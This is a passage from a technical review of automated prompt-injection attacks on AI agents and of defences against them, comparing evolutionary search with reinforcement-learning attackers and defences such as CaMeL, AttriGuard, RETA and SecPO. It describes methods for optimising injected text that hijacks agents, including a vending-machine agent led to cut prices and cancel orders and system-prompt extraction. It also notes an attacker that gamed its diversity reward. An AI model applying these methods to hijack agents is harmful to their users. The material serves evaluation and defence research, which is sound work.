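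Evolutionary search stores what it learns in the candidate database and leaves the mutator's weights unchanged, so the mutator benefits only from the past attempts that appear in its prompt. When the attacker moves to a new case and empties the database, nothing from the earlier search carries over to the mutator. Reinforcement learning updates the model's weights, so what it learns affects every later trigger and can carry over to new cases. But it requires a model the attacker can train, which for most people means a fairly small open one, whereas evolutionary search can use the best commercial model through an ordinary paid account.

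Nasr and colleagues used both methods, but never on the same defence, so their results cannot rank them.

### GRPO and the problem of equal rewards

Three of the published attackers, AutoInject, RL-Hammer and PISmith, train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The attacker model writes a group of *K* triggers for the same goal, and each trigger *i* receives a reward *R*ᵢ. GRPO then calculates how far each reward lies from the group's average:

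*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean(*R*₁, …, *R*_K)) / std(*R*₁, …, *R*_K)

GRPO computes each trigger's group-relative advantage by comparing its reward with the group's average. The update makes the tokens of triggers with a positive advantage more likely and those of triggers with a negative advantage less likely. A limit on how much each update can change these probabilities keeps training stable, and many versions add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Older algorithms train a second model to predict rewards, and GRPO saves that computation by using the group's average instead.

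Suppose the model writes eight calendar notes, and a note gets a reward of 1 if "marmalade" appears in the summary and 0 otherwise. If only one note works, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The successful note gets an advantage of 2.65 and each failed note gets −0.38, so the model shifts towards the note that worked. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean. The standard deviation is also zero, but implementations add a small constant to it, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the eight queries.

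AutoInject avoids such ties by adding its pairwise preference scores to the reward. However, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so tiny differences can produce advantages as large as big differences do. If four notes score 0.50 and four score 0.52, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if the scores had been 0.10 and 0.90. A feedback model's random errors can therefore move the weights as much as real differences in quality, at least until some triggers succeed and widen the range of rewards.

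### AutoInject against a rebuilt evolutionary search

AutoInject trains a separate copy of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, for each AgentDojo case. The model writes suffixes of up to 30 tokens, which follow a fixed handwritten injection. To compare AutoInject with evolutionary search, *Learning to Inject* gave both methods the same 1.5-billion-parameter generator, critic (GPT-4o mini) and budget of 260 queries per case.

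| Target | Cases | Evolutionary search | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 80 | 40.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemma3-4B | 80 | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 144 | 13.9% | 36.57% |

The difference on Qwen is two cases. On GPT-5 Nano it is 23 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 13 to 32 if the cases are independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. *Learning to Inject* concludes that training helps more as targets get harder.

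The third row, though, differs from the other two in its test cases as well as its difficulty. The tests on the small models used cases from all four AgentDojo environments, while those on GPT-5 Nano used only banking cases, which suited AutoInject unusually well. Over the full benchmark of 949 cases, AutoInject's ASR against GPT-5 Nano was 11.49%, or 109 cases. If about 53 of those came from banking, its ASR on the rest was only 7%. There is no corresponding figure for evolutionary search, so the size of its disadvantage outside banking is unknown. The researchers also adjusted AutoInject's training settings for the two small targets to stabilize training, but did not tune the search.

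### What happens with a weak mutator

The same study removed parts of AutoInject and measured the ASR on the banking cases again.

| Version | GPT-4.1 Nano | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Full AutoInject | 97.69% | 36.57% |
| Training without the feedback model | 95.14% | 25.00% |
| Feedback model without training | 88.32% | 19.44% |
| Neither | 90.51% | 17.36% |

The last version samples suffixes from the untrained model and keeps the best. On GPT-4.1 Nano this was nearly enough, so a more sophisticated method could add little. On GPT-5 Nano it did at least as well as the evolutionary search, perhaps because the mutator was too small to learn from the elites in its prompt.

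The feedback model's contribution supports that explanation. Without training, its judgements reach the generator only through the prompt, much as they reach a mutator in evolutionary search, and they added just three cases to plain sampling. With training, the same feedback added about 17. A model of this size apparently makes little use of feedback on earlier attempts when it is in the prompt, but GRPO can still build that feedback into the weights. Evolutionary search doesn't update the weights, so if the mutator can't learn from its prompt, the search amounts to sampling with extra compute.

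Random edits similarly fell behind training, even when scored with AutoInject's full reward. Over the whole benchmark, on GPT-4.1 Nano they reached 45.03% against AutoInject's 47.97%, but on Gemini 2.5 Flash they reached only 34.04% against 58.00%.

### How fair the comparison is

The rebuilt search was probably weaker than the original because it used a mutator with 1.5 billion parameters instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a third of the query budget, and a critic that had no access to the target's output.

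The mutator is the most serious of these. Giving both methods the same generator is the right way to isolate the algorithm, but it removes the main practical advantage of search, which is that the attacker can use a model they can't train. *Learning to Inject* acknowledges that the stronger mutator probably explains much of the original search's success, and predicts that a stronger generator would also help AutoInject. That may be true, but AutoInject has to train its generator, and an outsider can't train Gemini 2.5 Pro.

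Results on Meta-SecAlign 70B give a rough idea of how much the mutator could matter. AutoInject succeeded in 7 of 32 cases (21.88%), while the original search succeeded in 96% of its 80. AutoInject had fewer queries and its cases were the most difficult in the benchmark, so the results are far from comparable. Still, such a large gap in favour of search makes it hard to argue from the GPT-5 Nano result that training is better in general.

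Hiding the target's output from both methods hurt the evolutionary search more than AutoInject. The critic in the original search was designed to read the target's response and explain what went wrong, while AutoInject's preference score was designed to compare the wording of two suffixes without using the response.

The smaller budget is probably the least important difference, because the original search made most of its progress within 200 queries. A weaker mutator might need more queries to get as far, though.

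*Learning to Inject* did not repeat the comparison with a strong mutator. Its results show that GRPO outperforms evolutionary search when the model is small and feedback is restricted, but they do not establish that reinforcement learning is better in general.

### A later test with a larger model

Damianakis and Psounis (2026) come closer to the missing experiment in *AutoPI*. They could not run the search of Nasr and colleagues, but they compared other untrained searches with Climbing the Hill (CtH), an attacker trained by reinforcement learning against a series of increasingly robust targets.

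Their own system, AutoPI, uses Qwen3.6-35B to write injections and diagnose failures. In one mode, it starts from AgentDojo's standard template and rewrites it up to 600 times. In the other, it writes one injection for each of the 132 sub-techniques in a published taxonomy of 34 techniques, then tries three variants of each one that fails. They also ran the attack from *AutoDojo*, which describes its method as effectively an evolutionary search, with its list of best candidates as the population and attack success rate as the fitness. PIMiner, a fourth attacker, collects a library of strategies in advance and reuses it without changing any weights.

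The target was also Qwen3.6-35B. Except where noted, the budgets kept each attacker within the same total compute, including any preparation:

| Attacker | Prepared in advance | Attempts per case | ASR, all 949 cases | ASR without workspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CtH | Trained weights | 41 | 84.1% | 96.9% |
| AutoPI, rewriting the template | No | 601 | 68.2% | 86.9% |
| PIMiner | Strategy library | 32 | 57.3% | 81.7% |
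| AutoPI, covering the taxonomy | No | 529 | 42.9% | 73.6% |
| *AutoDojo* | No | About 100 per injection point | Not run | 62.2% |

*AutoDojo* used about three times its share of compute, which gave it an advantage in this comparison. CtH beat the best untrained search by 16 points on 949 cases, a gap too large to attribute to chance. Search therefore did not match a well-trained attacker on this target, even with a mutator more than twenty times the size of AutoInject's and a judge that reads the agent's transcript.

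But AutoPI only partly matches the evolutionary search that the comparison calls for, because it keeps no scored archive and never selects elites. Its 35-billion-parameter generator is also much weaker than the strongest commercial models. The resources used to train CtH are uncertain too. Damianakis and Psounis estimated its training at 78 GPU-hours, which they describe as a lower bound, after measuring one stage of a less compute-intensive version on their own hardware. The released attacker learned from paid frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, at a cost its developers did not report. A higher estimate would leave CtH with fewer than 41 attempts per case, but that might not reduce its success rate much, since it broke 42.6% of the cases on its first attempt.

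The methods performed almost equally against Claude Haiku 5.5, a much more robust target. Each mode of AutoPI broke 6 of 97 cases, and CtH broke 5. AgentDojo's template broke 4 by itself, and AutoPI always tries that template first. The runs did not have matched costs, and there were too few successes to show which method works better against robust models.

### RL-Hammer

AutoInject trains a new attacker for every case, while other systems train one attacker and reuse it. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, RL-Hammer, which trains Llama 3.1 8B on 310 attack goals from InjecAgent, a simpler benchmark in which the agent has only two tools.

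Ordinary GRPO reached an ASR of about 60% against Llama 3.1 8B but stayed near zero against robust models, because often every trigger in a group failed. Wen and colleagues solved this by running each trigger against two targets, one easy and one robust, and giving partial credit for success on either. If all eight triggers in a group fail on the robust target but three work on the easy one, the rewards differ and training can start. Training on the easy target first and switching later did not work, because the attacker became too specialised to transfer. Wen and colleagues also removed the penalty for drifting from the original model, since an attacker does not need to preserve its general abilities.

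On 100 held-out goals, RL-Hammer succeeded 98% of the time against GPT-4o and 72% against GPT-5. On AgentDojo, its attack success rate was 51% with GPT-4o and 26% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those agents completed the attacker's tasks only 63% and 40% of the time, respectively, even when the user asked for them directly, so part of the shortfall comes from the agents' limited ability to do the tasks.

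An attacker trained this way generalizes well to new goals but much less reliably to new models. In the table below, each row is for a model used in training alongside the easy target, and each column gives the attack success rate (ASR) on InjecAgent against one model.

| Trained against | GPT-4o | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 7% | 1% | 56% | 38% |
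| GPT-5 Mini | 5% | 92% | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 5% | 0% | 92% | 10% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26% | 2% | 0% | 24% | 77% |

Even training against GPT-5 Mini produced no successful attacks on GPT-5. An attacker may therefore have to retrain RL-Hammer for each new model. With 310 goals, eight triggers per goal and 40 passes through the data, one training run tests about 99,000 triggers, each against two targets. Wen and colleagues consider the number of queries the method's main limitation and point out that a provider might notice the traffic and ban the account.

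RL-Hammer also tends to settle on one pattern per training run, such as placing the same polite sentences before and after every goal. The attacker could then discard the trained model and use those sentences as a template. When Wen and colleagues rewarded diversity, the model learned to raise the measured diversity without changing its strategy, for example by changing capitalization or opening with an irrelevant question.

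*Learning to Inject* compared the two kinds of reuse by training AutoInject and RL-Hammer against GPT-5 Nano and testing the results on other models. With a fixed attack goal, AutoInject's suffixes succeeded 45.0% of the time against GPT-4o mini, compared with 22.9% for RL-Hammer, but neither exceeded 8% on the other three models reported. AutoInject's suffixes came from five cases chosen because the attack had worked well on them. RL-Hammer had a budget of 3,900 queries, about 4% of the number of triggers in its own recipe, so it might well have done better if fully trained.

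### PISmith

*PISmith* deals with rare successes without a second target. It trains Qwen3-4B with two changes to GRPO, both of which fade as successes become common. One rewards the model for keeping its output varied, because a model trained with GRPO otherwise tends to copy the first few triggers that work and stop exploring. The other multiplies the advantage of successful triggers by up to five. When only one trigger in a group of 15 succeeds, this raises its advantage from 3.7 to 16.7, a factor of about 4.5.

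The paper compares it with several untrained searches that also use Qwen3-4B. The best of them, Strategy, rewrites injections with a library of tactics and uses feedback to refine them. The figures below are averages over 13 benchmarks of question answering and other text tasks, not agent tasks.

| Target | Strategy search | PISmith, single attempt | PISmith, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no defence | 99% | 92% | 100% |
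| Qwen3-4B with PromptGuard | 92% | 89% | 96% |
| Qwen3-4B with PIGuard | 79% | 82% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B with Data Sentinel | 45% | 52% | 63% |
| Meta-SecAlign 8B | 21% | 87% | 100% |

These results resemble AutoInject's. An untrained search with a small mutator keeps up with PISmith on most of these targets but falls far behind on Meta-SecAlign 8B, which was trained to resist injections. Training an attacker does not guarantee an advantage, since ordinary GRPO reached only 5% on that model, well below the search. The trained attackers also received a prompt that described a tactic, but this alone cannot explain PISmith's success, because ordinary GRPO had the same prompt.

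On AgentDojo, PISmith's ASR over ten attempts was 78% against GPT-4o mini and 38% against GPT-5 Nano. Its training data included some of the workspace cases used in the test. Adding training tasks from a second agent benchmark raised the GPT-5 Nano figure to 75%, so much of the difficulty had come from the narrow training data.

### One-off attacks and reusable attackers

Suppose training takes *T* queries and the trained attacker then uses *a* queries per case, while a search uses *q*. Over *n* cases, the trained attacker needs fewer queries once

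*n* > *T* / (*q* − *a*).

*PISmith* used 15,000 queries for training and then ten per case. The Strategy search averaged 114 queries per case and PAIR averaged 44. PISmith therefore uses fewer queries in total than Strategy after about 144 cases, and fewer than PAIR after about 444. Over the study's 1,700 cases, PISmith used 32,000 queries, compared with 194,140 for Strategy and 74,460 for PAIR.

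This count excludes the compute used for training and for writing triggers, and it weights all successes equally. It does explain why the same method can look efficient in one paper and wasteful in another. Someone who wants to get one note past one assistant has no use for the other 143 cases. A developer who tests hundreds of tasks and repeats the tests for every new version could quickly save as much compute as the training used, as long as the attacker still works on the new version.

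An attacker can reuse what it finds across cases without training weights. PIMiner keeps a library of strategies that it draws on in later cases, and *AutoDojo* looks for a single injection that works across different user requests. AutoInject, by contrast, trains again on every case. But one of its nonsense suffixes, built around a repeated religious word, also worked on 70 of AgentDojo's 949 cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash, though on only two with GPT-5 Nano.

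A trained attacker also has an advantage when attempts are limited. CtH's 42.6% success rate on the first attempt is more useful to someone who can send only one invitation than a high success rate after 600 rewrites.

### GPT-Red and the training of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes the largest known attacker of this kind, a red-teaming model trained with as much compute as some of the company's largest post-training runs. Post-training is the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from text. OpenAI has not released the red-teaming model.

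GPT-Red learned by self-play against a varied group of defender models that trained at the same time. It earned rewards for causing failures such as successful injections, while the defenders earned rewards for resisting and for finishing their original tasks. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped working and GPT-Red had to find new ones. The variety of defenders seems to matter, because according to Damianakis and Psounis, GPT-Red relied on a narrow class of strategies when it trained against only one defender.

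OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a copy of the competition arena used by Dziemian and colleagues, with scenarios it had not been trained on. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%. OpenAI does not report how many attempts each made, so GPT-Red may have done better partly because it tried more times.

In a test, GPT-Red attacked a live AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation in which it could see the agent's tool calls, which is the same procedure as optimising a trigger on a private copy. The resulting attack also worked on the real agent, and GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals: to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to have the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and to cancel another customer's order.

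OpenAI also compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 on ten scenarios involving data theft by a coding agent. GPT-5.5 received instructions to attack but no special training. GPT-Red succeeded in more scenarios and used fewer tokens. This is some evidence that training helps even when the alternative is a strong general model, but ten scenarios is a small sample, and OpenAI only prompted GPT-5.5 rather than running an evolutionary search with it.

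An early version of GPT-Red discovered what OpenAI calls a novel class of attack, which imitates a model's own reasoning. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. Nasr and colleagues did not notice anything as new in their evolutionary searches, most of which ended after a few dozen queries. Self-play keeps pushing the attacker to find new tactics long after familiar ones have stopped working. This may matter more here than whether the attacker's improvements are stored in model weights or in a database.

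OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to produce training data. It had used weaker predecessors to train each production model since GPT-5.3, and used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, and the imitation-reasoning attacks now succeed less than 10% of the time. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark for direct injection, the model fails a sixth as often as the company's best production model of four months earlier. OpenAI found no loss in general capabilities and no increase in unnecessary refusals.

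The 0.05% success rate is an average over attempts, so it is not comparable with the share of cases in which a search finds a successful attack. If every attempt had a 0.05% chance, 800 independent attempts would succeed at least once 33% of the time. The rate also measures resistance to the same attacker that supplied the training data. For the same release, OpenAI's system card reports more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks, but does not say that GPT-Red carried it out.

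Training a defence on an attacker's output works best if that output is varied, but attackers rewarded only for success tend to repeat themselves. More than 99% of CtH's successful injections contained some claim of authority, and they covered 21 of the taxonomy's 34 techniques, compared with 31 for AutoPI's taxonomy mode. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment by He and colleagues that added attacks from a reinforcement-learning attacker to a defence's training data. The ASR of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, because the added attacks were mostly variations on two templates.

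## Defences and models that resist the search

A search can fail to find a working trigger for three reasons. Suppose an attacker wants the calendar assistant to create an entry called "marmalade", and 800 notes have failed. The software around the assistant may block new entries while the assistant prepares a summary, so no note can succeed. The assistant may be able to create the entry but seldom follow instructions in invitations. Or a working note may exist, but the search was too weak to find it. The attack success rate (ASR) is 0% in all three cases, but only the software block guarantees that more searching won't raise it.

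### Designs that close the path

Plan-then-execute defences make the agent plan its actions before it reads any outside text. In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, a planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program specifying which tools to call and in what order. If a step needs information from outside text, such as the time of a meeting from an invitation, a second model with no tools extracts it. CaMeL also tracks where each value came from, so it can block a call that would send private data to an untrusted recipient.

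For Thursday's summary, the program reads the entries, has the second model summarise them and shows the result. It has no step that creates an entry, and the invitation can't add such a step. Every candidate trigger would get the same score, so a search with 80,000 queries would achieve no more than one with 800. Nasr and colleagues left such designs out for this reason. He, Wang and colleagues also left them out, arguing that a reliable comparison needs tasks in which both security and usefulness depend on outside text.

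Planning ahead blocks only some of an attacker's goals. He, Zhu and colleagues distinguish attacks on control flow, which need a tool that the user's task does not, from attacks on data flow, which change the arguments of a call that the agent would make anyway. If the user asks for a meeting reminder, planning ahead does not stop a false time in the invitation from reaching the reminder. It also would not keep "marmalade" out of the summary, because the second model reads the note and writes the summary.

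Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, found a similar limit with a reference monitor, an ordinary program that checks an agent's actions from outside the model. In 1,350 trials, the monitor rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records, and no file outside the permitted area disappeared. But when the attack came through a component with valid permission, files inside that area disappeared in 31 of 42 trials.

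How much utility CaMeL loses by blocking attacks depends on the tasks. He, Zhu and colleagues measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% for CaMeL under static attacks, with about 20% less utility and five times as many tokens. On the tasks in *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that tamper with the user's task, CaMeL's ASR was 1.3%, but it completed only 13.3% of users' tasks when there was no attack.

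*AutoDojo* sorts user requests into three kinds, which can help predict where such losses will occur. Some requests specify the action and all its details, some specify the action but leave details to outside text, and some leave the action itself open, such as "do whatever the organiser asks". A fixed plan can handle the first two kinds. It can handle the third only if outside text determines the tool, which is nearly the same access an attacker needs. *AutoDojo* found attacks considerably more successful on these open requests than on the others.

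Progent restricts tool calls to those the user's request seems to need, and its effectiveness can depend heavily on the attack. On a GPT-4o mini agent, five defences kept the ASR of the standard attack near zero, but only Progent also kept it low against *AutoDojo*. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, however, Progent lowered the mean ASR only from 17.0% to 15.4%. One likely reason is that attacks that tamper with the user's own task can often use tools the task already permits.

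### Checking actions against the user's request

AttriGuard, a defence by He, Zhu and colleagues, lets the agent plan as it goes. Whenever the agent proposes a tool call, AttriGuard reruns the step with the user's request intact and the outside text rewritten to weaken anything that might steer the agent. If the agent no longer proposes the call, the outside text probably caused it, so AttriGuard blocks it. MELON runs the reverse test, removing the user's request instead.

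The rerun copies the history of the original run, because two independent runs would soon diverge for harmless reasons. AttriGuard also tries several degrees of rewriting, because light rewriting may leave a disguised instruction intact and heavy rewriting may remove details that a legitimate call needs, such as a meeting time. A call survives if the rerun produces one with the same purpose, even if the exact arguments differ.

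Static attacks on AttriGuard had a success rate of 0% with four models on two benchmarks. The defence lowered utility by about 3% and doubled the number of tokens. He, Zhu and colleagues then adapted the attack framework of Nasr and colleagues, assuming an attacker with full knowledge of AttriGuard and what they call a substantial query budget. With Gemini 2.5, the attack success rate was 6.6% for AttriGuard and between 29.5% and 82.0% for other defences that had done well in static tests.

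The search achieved high rates against other defences, so AttriGuard's low rate is probably not just the result of a weak attack. However, a defence's developers have less reason than an outsider to keep improving an attack on it, and AttriGuard's developers acknowledge that it has no proof of robustness. AttriGuard does not try to stop attacks that only change the agent's text, so its scope would include the marmalade entry but not the marmalade summary.

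He, Wang and colleagues train the agent to do the checking itself. In their method, reasoning-enabled task alignment (RETA), the agent reads a tool's output and then reasons about whether its next action follows from the user's request. Reinforcement learning rewards the agent for ignoring the injection, finishing the user's task and producing this reasoning. The user's request is a better reference point than the suspicious text because the attacker can't reword the request.

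RETA was tested on two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, against six adaptive attacks, including an OpenEvolve-based search. Each attack succeeded on fewer than 10% of the 40 cases chosen for each model as especially vulnerable. The average success rates across the six attacks were 2.92% and 3.75%, or 7 and 9 successes in 240 tests per model. The agents kept most of their utility under RETA, both with and without an attack.

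A real attacker could try all six methods, though. Together they broke at most 17.5% of the cases on one model and 22.5% on the other, assuming no two methods succeeded on the same case. Even these limits are low compared with the success rates against existing defences in the same study. On Qwen3-4B, the best adaptive attack on each existing defence reached an average ASR of 41.8%, compared with 21.7% for the best static attack.

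### Short searches and long campaigns

In *AutoDojo*, a search of only six iterations got past PIGuard in more than a quarter of cases, although PIGuard had blocked every static attack on the same GPT-4o mini agent. When such a weak search succeeds, it is strong evidence against a defence, because a better search should do at least as well, but its failure is much weaker evidence that a defence works.

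Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) ran much longer searches in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. Their attacker was a user trying to extract three secrets from a chatbot's system prompt, so the study concerns direct injection, not agent hijacking. Each round tested ten prompts and carried the best five forward for a language model to rewrite. Gemini 2.5 Pro was both attacker and target, with its safety filters off.

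After 25 rounds, none of the defences had leaked all three secrets. The researchers then continued the search until the leak score reached 0.9, which normally meant all three had leaked, or until 500 rounds had passed.

| Defence | Round in which it broke | Prompts tested |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of user input | 39 | 390 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 | 490 |
| Markers around user input | 84 | 840 |
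| Explicit priorities for instructions | 247 | 2,470 |
| Security rules before and after the input | 277 | 2,770 |

With the 800-query budget that Nasr and colleagues used, an evaluator would have reported that two of these defences failed and three held. The order could change in a repeat, because each defence had only one extended campaign. In every successful campaign, the score stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped to 0.9 or more in a single round, so a flat curve is poor evidence that continuing the search would fail.

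Output filtering, which blocks any response containing text from the system prompt, had no recorded leaks in 15,000 attacks, whether used alone or with the other defences. This result was almost guaranteed, because the leak score also counted only exact matches with the system prompt. A response that gave a secret with hyphens between its letters could pass the filter and still score zero. The filter is useful for blocking exact copies, but the experiment did not measure whether secrets leaked in other forms.

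Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that sells tools for verifying AI systems, conclude that every defence relying on the model eventually broke. But their data include a partial exception. With all the defences except the output filter in place, 5,000 attacks produced 23 minor leaks, none scoring above 0.1. Leaking a single secret would have scored 0.3, so none of these attacks revealed a secret.

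They also attacked three models that had their normal safety settings on but no added defences. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 disclosed everything within 10 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its peak score of 0.9. But each model served as its own attacker, so Claude may have been harder to attack, less effective as an attacker or more prone to refuse that role, or some combination of these.

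### Training on triggers that a search has found

Developers can use successful triggers as training data, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red's injections. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) did this with a search instead of a trained attacker. In each of 30 rounds per training example, an attacker model wrote eight candidate injections, the model under training responded to them, and a judge rated the responses from 1 to 10. The best candidate went into the next round. The search required 240 evaluations per example, or about 4.6 million over 19,157 examples.

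The search always attacked the latest version of the model, so a trigger stopped scoring well once the model had learned to resist it. Training Llama 3.1 8B this way took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, not counting the attacker and judge models, which ran through a paid service. Chen, Peng and colleagues then trained the larger Qwen3.6-27B on the stored triggers without a new search, which took 7 hours on eight GPUs.

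SecPO also changes what the model learns from each example. Training compares a desirable answer *y*₊, which does what the user asked, with an undesirable answer *y*₋, which follows the injection. Let π be the model in training, π₀ the original model and *x* the input with the injection. Both SecPO and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method behind Meta-SecAlign, minimise −log σ(*m*), where σ(*m*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*m*)) and

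*m* = β [log π(*y*₊ | *x*) − log π(*y*₋ | *x*)] − β [log π₀(*y*₊ | *x*′) − log π₀(*y*₋ | *x*′)].

In DPO, *x*′ is the same input, including the injection, so the method measures progress from the original model's behaviour under the injection's influence. In SecPO, *x*′ is the input without the injection, so the reference is the original model's normal behaviour.

For example, suppose the original model gives the proper summary a log-probability 30 units higher than the attacker's answer when the invitation is clean, but 10 units lower when it contains the note. With β at 0.1, *m* starts at 0 for DPO and −4 for SecPO. The strength of each update is proportional to σ(−*m*), which is 0.50 for DPO and 0.98 for SecPO. Once training has restored the 30-unit advantage, these values fall to 0.02 and 0.50, so DPO has almost stopped updating while SecPO continues to make the attacker's answer less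 likely. A note that never affected the original model gets the same weight under both methods, so SecPO gives more weight to the triggers that worked.

The following results are for Qwen3.6-27B. The text tasks are questions with accompanying data, some of which contains an injection.

| Test | Original model | Meta-SecAlign's method | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, evolutionary search on AgentDojo, 800 queries | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
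| ASR, evolutionary search on text tasks, 800 queries | 100% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| ASR, TAP on text tasks, 800 queries | 100% | 90.1% | 12.5% |
| ASR, PISmith on text tasks, ten attempts | 98.1% | 94.0% | 1.8% |
| Utility on AgentDojo without an attack | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |

The AgentDojo result is the best evidence so far of a model that resists evolutionary search. The test used the 80 cases and query budget of Nasr and colleagues, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the mutator, and one of the original researchers confirmed the reproduction. The same search broke 63 cases when the model was defended with Meta-SecAlign's method and 7 with SecPO, so a weak search can't explain the difference. Blocked calls can't explain it either, because the agent could still make the calls the attacker wanted.

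SecPO's training data contained no agent tasks, which makes its transfer to AgentDojo more impressive. However, with seven successful attacks in 80, the 95% interval for the attack success rate is about 4% to 17%, and restarting the search might break more cases. The defence also depends on the surrounding software to identify untrusted text for the model. All the AgentDojo figures, including those for the original model, come from an agent that repeats the user's request after outside text.

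Training on the searched triggers reduced attack success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5 compared with Meta-SecAlign, depending on the attack and model. Replacing DPO with SecPO reduced them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6.

### Why a larger collection of attacks can train a weaker defence

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes an experiment in which the more successful of two attackers produced the worse training data. Researchers ran two reinforcement-learning attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282.

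The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on PISmith's attacks and another on RL-Hammer's, then tested both with three attacks not used in training. The most successful of the three had an attack success rate of 47.5% against the copy trained on PISmith's attacks and 27.5% against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

These rates are 19 and 11 of 40 tasks, all chosen because simple attacks had succeeded on them against the untrained model. If the two results were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 41 points, so chance could explain it. The smaller collection also gave the better defence in three of the four setups tested, but four coin tosses would give at least three heads 31% of the time. The experiment does show that the number of successful attacks is an unreliable guide to their value as training data.

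The researchers attribute the gap at least partly to repetition. An attacker that finds a working technique, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, tends to reuse it across tasks. If 6,900 of 7,000 calendar notes make that claim, a model trained on them can do well by learning to distrust that one kind of statement, and the other 100 notes have little influence on its weights. A model can't do well this way on 4,000 notes spread evenly over eight pretexts. The variety checks in PISmith and RL-Hammer do not prevent this repetition because they measure only wording.

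The PIPETTE system sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacker an extra reward for techniques it has not used before. It then trains the agent to check each action against the user's request, much as RETA does. Static attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the two small models trained this way, but searches with about 250 attempts succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 vulnerable tasks. The trained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86% before training, so it had not simply learned to stop whenever something looked suspicious.

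SecPO reached similar robustness without a reward for new techniques, although its attacker was prompted to write diverse injections. The attacker may also have varied its techniques because the target model kept changing, and a technique stopped working once the model had learned to resist it. In the comparison reported by Zorz, both attackers collected their triggers before the retraining began, so they could keep using a technique that worked.

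### The 900 failed queries against Claude Sonnet 5

Leong's study, first published in August 2026, tested whether planted text could make agents delete files. An evolutionary search against Claude Sonnet 5 used 900 queries over 20 generations and had no successes. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the candidates, and each scored 1 if it worked and 0 if it failed.

Every candidate scored zero, so the search was equivalent to drawing 900 samples from GPT-4.1 mini. If each sample had the same chance of success, that chance was probably below 0.33%, because a higher chance would have produced at least one success in more than 95% of such runs. This limit applies only to notes this mutator would write under these instructions. A critic might have detected that some notes made the agent hesitate or mention the files, and a stronger mutator could have used that feedback.

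Leong's adaptive attacker defeated prompt-based defences on other models, but those models were already vulnerable and in some cases followed one fixed text 40% to 100% of the time. Its success against them is therefore weak evidence of how well it would perform against a robust model.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that stronger attacker models found more working injections against the same targets. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the most robust target resisted in 87% of scenarios after 150 queries, but in only 66% by the end of the full budget. An attack from an existing toolkit broke 2 of 80 scenarios, and giving it more turns did not seem to help. The study's own optimiser broke 6 of 80 within 25 queries, although a difference of four cases could be chance. A prepared library of strategies helped weaker attackers most, so GPT-4.1 mini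 might have benefited from one.

A different search has succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for agents that browse the web, allowed up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 tasks. The original injections worked on 2.05% of the tasks, and the adaptive search raised this to 30.66%. The search succeeded on 40.57% of tasks where the attacker only wanted to change the agent's answer, and on 7.90% of tasks where the agent had to change something in an application. Sonnet 5 was still the most robust of the seven models tested, with GPT-5.5 next at 65.23%.

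Deleting files is a change of the second kind, and Sonnet 5 resisted more than 90% of those attacks in *BrowseSafe++*. Leong's null result is therefore unsurprising, and either a resistant model or a weak search could explain it. Repeating the run with a strong mutator and a graded score would help distinguish these explanations. An exact repeat may be impossible, because Leong released no code or data and accessed the models through a gateway whose labels do not prove which version responded.

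### What a defence evaluation should disclose

A low ASR is informative only if readers can tell why the attacks failed. If a defence makes some of the attacker's goals impossible, the evaluator should state which ones and report the remaining cases separately. To find the cause of a failure, the evaluator can directly instruct the agent to perform the attacker's task with the defence in place. If the software still blocks the call, no trigger could have succeeded. If the agent tries but makes a mistake, the attack failed because the agent wasn't competent enough to carry out the task.

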